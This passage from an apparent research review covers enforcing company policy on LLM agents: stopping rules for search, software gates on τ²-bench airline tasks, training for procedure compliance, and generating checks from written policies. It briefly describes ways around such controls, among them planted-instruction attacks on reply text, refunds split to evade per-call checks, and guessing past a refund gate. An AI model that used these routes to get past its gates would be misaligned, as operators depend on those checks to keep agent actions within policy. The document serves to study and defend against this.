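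After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether that result was useful. Wherever they recorded these judgments, models called a failed source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching. After judging five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 292 questions and Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions. It answered only one of them when left alone, but was right on 114 when the harness made it answer.

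An agent that answers after five bad results isn't necessarily reacting to them, since it might always answer at that step. The researchers therefore compare decisions at the same step, using what they call a time-matched contrast. In group $a$, the agent has judged every result so far useless. In group $b$, it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. If $p_t^a$ and $p_t^b$ are the shares of agents that answer after $t$ results, the contrast is

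$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_{t=3}^{6} w_t\,(p_t^a - p_t^b)}{\sum_{t=3}^{6} w_t}, \qquad w_t = \frac{n_t^a\, n_t^b}{n_t^a + n_t^b},$$

where $n_t^a$ and $n_t^b$ are the numbers of decisions in each group. Suppose two agents have each seen five results. One judged all five useless, and the other found the second one useful. The rule tells the first agent to answer and the second to continue. An agent that follows the rule has a positive $\Delta$, and one that stops by the clock has a $\Delta$ of zero.

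The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the six patterns of failure, with $\Delta$ in brackets.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing added | 19.2 (−0.11) | 26.3 (−0.02) | 44.8 (−0.06) | 50.9 (−0.07) |
| Rule stated in the prompt | 20.6 (−0.31) | 26.7 (+0.09) | 43.9 (−0.18) | 52.6 (+0.08) |
| Running count of useless results shown | 36.0 (−0.24) | 26.6 (−0.14) | 42.6 (−0.15) | not run |
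| Budget stated, with a countdown | 32.8 (−0.18) | 31.2 (−0.10) | 46.4 (−0.20) | 58.1 (0.00) |
| Rule enforced | 23.7 (+0.33) | 32.8 (+0.37) | 47.4 (+0.33) | 57.2 (+0.33) |
| Rule enforced and budget stated | 37.5 (+0.21) | 33.7 (+0.27) | 47.8 (+0.20) | 57.8 (+0.19) |

When the prompt stated the rule, two models followed it partly, and the other two answered early regardless of what they had judged. Showing agents the running count didn't make them stop based on it either, but that prompt only asked them to weigh continuing against answering. No condition both showed the count and stated the limit of five, so the models might have followed the written rule if they had also seen the count.

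The harness enforced the rule by leaving the agent only the `finish` action after the fifth useless judgment. This makes a positive $\Delta$ certain, so the gain in correct answers is more informative. Correct answers rose by 2.6 to 6.4 points for the open models and 9.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A negative $\Delta$ isn't always a fault, because an agent that has found something useful may reasonably answer. To allow for this, the researchers separately estimated the effect of each further useless judgment. In the three smaller models, each one lowered the chance of answering by 1 to 2 points without help and raised it by 15 to 17 points under the enforced rule.

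Stating the budget beat the enforced rule by 9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and came within two points of it for the other three models. But the two methods produced different behavior when the deadline moved from 8 actions to 16. The stopping point stayed the same under the enforced rule, while the smaller models with a stated budget typically waited until the sixteenth action. They made about twice as many tool calls on a failed source and got no more answers right. Qwen3-32B changed less with a stated budget, answering one step later and making 46% more tool calls.

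That difference matters to an owner who pays for each call. An owner with a short, fixed limit could get most of the benefit from a few sentences about the budget. When the prompt stated the budget and put a price on each search, Claude Haiku 4.5 even did 5.3 points better than under the enforced rule, although it answered nearly every question regardless of the evidence.

The enforced rule also has drawbacks. Asking for judgments takes three to five extra model calls per question, though for three of the open models, software that looked for keywords in the agent's own reasoning worked nearly as well. The limit of five suited sources that recover quickly, but when a source recovered only after five failures, the rule made the agent give up just too soon and lowered Qwen3-8B's success by 21 points.

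Enforcing this rule raises the score by making agents answer from memory, so it doesn't ground the answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this memory can be out of date or wrong. The refund agent would need a different final step, such as reporting that it couldn't find the evidence.

Stronger models may need less help. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose decisions to stop partly followed the evidence without prompting. Enforcement raised its overall score on 100 questions by 2.2 points, a gain that was not statistically significant.

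### Gates on airline bookings

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent's instructions contain the airline's policy, so the study compares stating the policy with stating it and also using gates to enforce a few of its rules.

The airline's tools accept any well-formed call. If the agent calls `cancel_reservation` on a ticket that the policy bars it from canceling, the tool cancels it and reports no error. For gpt-4o-mini, 78% of failures were silent like this. A gate is a short program that reads the call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. Adding four gates raised the model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repeat with 750 new runs of the same tasks gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that succeeded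 on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

If the gates caused this improvement, it should appear mainly where they rejected something. They fired on 26 of the 50 tasks, where success rose by 19.2 points. On the other 24 tasks, it rose by 5.0 points. Together these account for the overall gain:

$$\frac{26}{50} \times 19.2 + \frac{24}{50} \times 5.0 \approx 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4.$$

The 5.0-point rise has a confidence interval from −5.0 to +14.2, so it could be due to chance. About 10 of the 12.4 points come from tasks where a gate acted.

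The researchers also compared each rejected call with the benchmark's correct solution. A gate's precision is the share of its rejected calls that are absent from the correct solution. The comparison covers the four gates and a fifth that the researchers left out of the main test.

| Gate | Calls rejected | Rejected wrongly | Precision (%) | Change in success without the gate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
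| Cancellation must meet the policy's conditions | 161 | 0 | 100 | −2 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 | 78 | +3 |
| Baggage changes must follow the allowance | 42 | 40 | 5 | +3 |
| Basic economy rule (not in the main test) | 18 | 3 | 83 | +6 |
| Passenger count can't change | 9 | 0 | 100 | +4 |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the 12-point gain. It made half of all the rejections, its rejections were all correct, and it was the only gate whose removal lowered success. But removing it lowered success by only 2 points, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. The case against the baggage gate is clearer, since it blocked 40 legitimate changes and stopped 2 bad ones. An agent can't bypass a badly written gate the way it can disregard a badly written instruction.

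The audit probably undervalues the rule that an agent must read a record before changing it. If an agent tried to make the right change without reading the record, this gate would block it, and the audit would count that as a wrong rejection because the correct solution includes the same change. The audit would also count it as wrong if a gate blocked the unchecked refund.

The cancellation gate looks up the facts itself, so it can prevent an invalid cancellation even if the agent never investigates. The reading gate instead makes the agent obtain the record. For refunds, a gate like the cancellation gate would read both charges and reject a refund unless the order numbers match. This would protect the shop's money, but the agent could still pass the check by guessing.

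Gates are especially useful against false claims. In one task, a customer misstates facts to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. In each configuration tested, the agent succeeded in all 16 runs with gates and in at most one run without them. But after a rejection, the agent still has to work out how to finish the task. In another task, the gate repeatedly blocked gpt-4o-mini, which failed all five attempts.

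The evidence is weaker for gpt-5.2, a stronger model. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the confidence interval for the gain runs from +0.4 to +20.8 points, and the researchers did not repeat the test.

Two controls suggest where gates are unnecessary. The retail tools in τ²-bench already reject many forbidden calls, and success there fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates added, a difference that could be chance. Most of the drop came from a faulty gate that blocked corrected retries. In a general test of function calling, the gate never fired in 200 tasks.

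### Gates compared with reminders

Reddy and colleagues did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully would have worked as well. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Without help, the agent succeeded on all ten attempts at 5 of the 22 tasks. Repeating the policy before every action and asking the agent to reconsider raised this to at most 6. Checks in software raised it to 11, and average success rose from 45.0% to 68.5%.

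This is the most direct evidence that enforcement improves results beyond what a reminder does, although it comes from only a few tasks and from models from 2025. The software also explained each rejection, so some of the gain may come from well-timed advice.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of blocking a tool call from the effect of explaining why it was blocked. They ran five Qwen models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. One version of their gate returned a message stating only that the call had not run. The other version's message also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

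| Measure | No gate | Gate, no explanation | Gate with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed (%) | 72.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Calls blocked | — | 983 | 719 |
| Blocked actions later carried out properly (%) | — | 5.5 | 9.1 |

Explanations reduced repeated attempts and helped agents meet the missing requirement, but agents still recovered from fewer than one in ten blocked actions. Agents should never have carried out some of the blocked actions. The difference in completed tasks between the two gates could be due to chance.

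Unlike the airline gates, these gates didn't improve task success. They had little harm to prevent, since the researchers found forbidden changes in only 28 of 1,390 runs without a gate, and there were none with the gate. Enforcement here makes a rare violation impossible, which hardly affects the average score.

### Blocking a call or ending the run

Elkoussy and Perez tested two responses to a violation in AgentLTL, their language for rules about traces. "Block and warn" stops the call and tells the agent what was wrong, but if the agent immediately repeats the same call, the harness runs it. "Soft block" has no such exception and ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The table gives the average compliance score, which is the weighted share of constraints that the trace satisfies.

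| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Soft block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Blocking with a warning improved compliance for five of the seven models. The other two, which had the highest scores without enforcement, complied less. Accuracy rose by about two points on average. Agents can override the warning, though they seldom did, so this setting is closer to a reminder at the moment of the mistake than to a strict gate.

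Soft block did worse than no enforcement for three models. The paper calls it the worst setting for four of the seven, but its figures show only three. Ending a run prevents the agent from completing its remaining required steps, and Kimi-K2.6 lost 11 points of compliance that way after gaining 6 from warnings. The researchers can't yet explain when enforcement helps and when it hurts.

### Training a model to follow the procedure

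The same score can serve as a training signal. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 300 short procedures. The reward for each attempt was

$$R = 0.5\,C + 0.25\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.25\,e^{-d},$$

where $C$ is the compliance score, $R_{\text{answer}}$ depends on whether the answer is right, and $d$ measures how far the trace is from a correct one.

On the full 360-task benchmark, accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and compliance from 0.562 to 0.775. The average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, because the untrained model often cycled through the tools without making progress. The trained model's compliance was close to the unaided score of Gemma-4-31B, which has almost eight times as many parameters.

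The model probably didn't just memorize the training procedures. Accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% on 39 tasks with patterns it had not seen in training, and from 23.1% to 61.5% on 39 tasks with unfamiliar tool names. It still failed every task in one group that combined nested loops with branches.

It's unclear how much the compliance part of the reward contributed, since the researchers did not train a model without it. The tools also do only simple arithmetic. The trained model was better at following the procedure in the prompt, but it still broke constraints worth more than a fifth of the total weight. An owner would still need a software gate for any rule that an agent must never break.

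### Turning a written policy into checks

Somebody has to write the gates, and company policies are long. Zwerdling and colleagues automated most of the work:

1. A language model reads the policy and assigns each relevant statement to a tool. For example, the rule that a customer can cancel within 24 hours of booking belongs to `cancel_reservation`.
2. It writes examples of requests that comply with each rule and requests that violate it.
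3. A model turns the examples into software tests, then writes a checking function for each tool.
4. Software runs the tests, and the model revises the function until it passes or runs out of attempts.
5. When the agent proposes a call, the function examines its arguments and the conversation, and can look up further facts with read-only tools.

Each step can introduce mistakes. The best model for the first step missed 23% of the relevant policy passages. The generated functions passed an average of 82% of 61 tests written by a person when people had assigned the rules to tools, and 75% when a model had assigned them. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may write better checks.

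In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) counted defects in the rules a model extracted from two τ²-bench policies. Five passes over each policy produced 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the shop. Of these, 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules had structural defects that would have stopped them from working properly.

The policy says to authenticate the customer at the start of every conversation. One extracted rule blocked all tools until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the shop's agent could never have used any tool. An employee would never read the policy that way, but a software gate enforces the rule exactly as written. Extraction with a larger model produced a similar rule that would have blocked every call in the airline tasks.

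Yu and colleagues' software finds such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. This comparison can't show whether a workable rule matches the policy's meaning. A telecom policy said to check that a bill is overdue before asking for payment, but the model produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. To catch errors like this, they replay the rules on recordings of earlier successful runs. The telecom rule would have blocked 47 of 49 legitimate requests.

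With the repaired rules in place, the share of database-changing calls that violated a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Task success did not decline. Under a more lenient reading of the rule about customer confirmation, the airline's original rate was 36.8%. The agent also made only a third as many changes with the gate.

Other systems use mathematical tools to check calls or verify the checks themselves. Yu and colleagues describe a method by Winston, Winston and Just in which a language model and a person help translate a policy into logical constraints, and a solver tests every call against them. In *interwhen* (2026), a model writes a function that checks where a refund will go before the agent can cancel an order, along with a proof that the function matches a formal version of the rule. Sankar and colleagues also prove that their gate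 allows a call only if the formal policy allows it.

Such a proof covers only the step from formal rule to running code. If the formal rule misstates the policy, the gate will still enforce the rule as written. Sankar and colleagues had people review and correct the 45 rules a model had drafted, and they note that the proofs wouldn't catch an error in that step.

### What a gate can't check

Some rules depend on what a person meant. For example, a policy may allow a change only if the customer agrees to it, and customers can agree in many ways. *PolicyGuard* (2026) criticizes an earlier system for checking messages against a list of keywords, which a paraphrase can defeat. It instead has a second model read the whole conversation before each change. This can handle a paraphrase, but it makes the check probabilistic again. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt this method, runs took 74% longer.

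A gate also acts only when the agent proposes a call, so it can't notice that a required call is missing. Elkoussy and Perez state the limit formally. Software can block a call for breaking a constraint $\kappa$ only if the violation is already permanent. If $p$ is the trace up to and including that call, this means

$$\{\,x : p \text{ followed by } x \text{ satisfies } \kappa\,\} = \varnothing,$$

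so no further calls $x$ could put things right. A refund before the lookups is such a violation. A missing message to the customer isn't, because the agent could still send it. A completion gate could refuse to let the agent finish until it does. *PolicyGuide* takes another approach and keeps track of each request's unmet steps throughout the conversation, so that it can prompt the agent to complete them.

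An agent's replies can also cause harm. In Sankar and colleagues' tests with planted instructions, attacks aimed at the reply text still succeeded in 30.2% of customer service and travel runs with their gate, compared with 41.0% without it.

A series of calls can break a policy even if each one passes its own check. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes several forms of this, including one in which amounts add up to a forbidden total. If a shop limits refunds to $100 per customer each month, a gate that checks only the amount of each call would allow five refunds of $49.99. A gate with access to the customer's earlier refunds could stop the third.

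Strict rules can also prevent much of an agent's legitimate work. In another set of tests, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change them. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Yu and colleagues tightened one rule for an agent in a workplace chat system and reduced executed attacks from 15 of 105 to none. The agent then completed 14.3% of its ordinary tasks, down from 57.1%.

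Stopping an agent can cause harm if it has already changed something. If the harness ends a run after the refund but before the message, the customer gets money without an explanation. A half-finished transfer between two accounts would be worse. Elkoussy and Perez warn that the right response may be to undo earlier steps or call a person, depending on the task. Their experiments couldn't test this because they used arithmetic tools, which leave nothing to undo.
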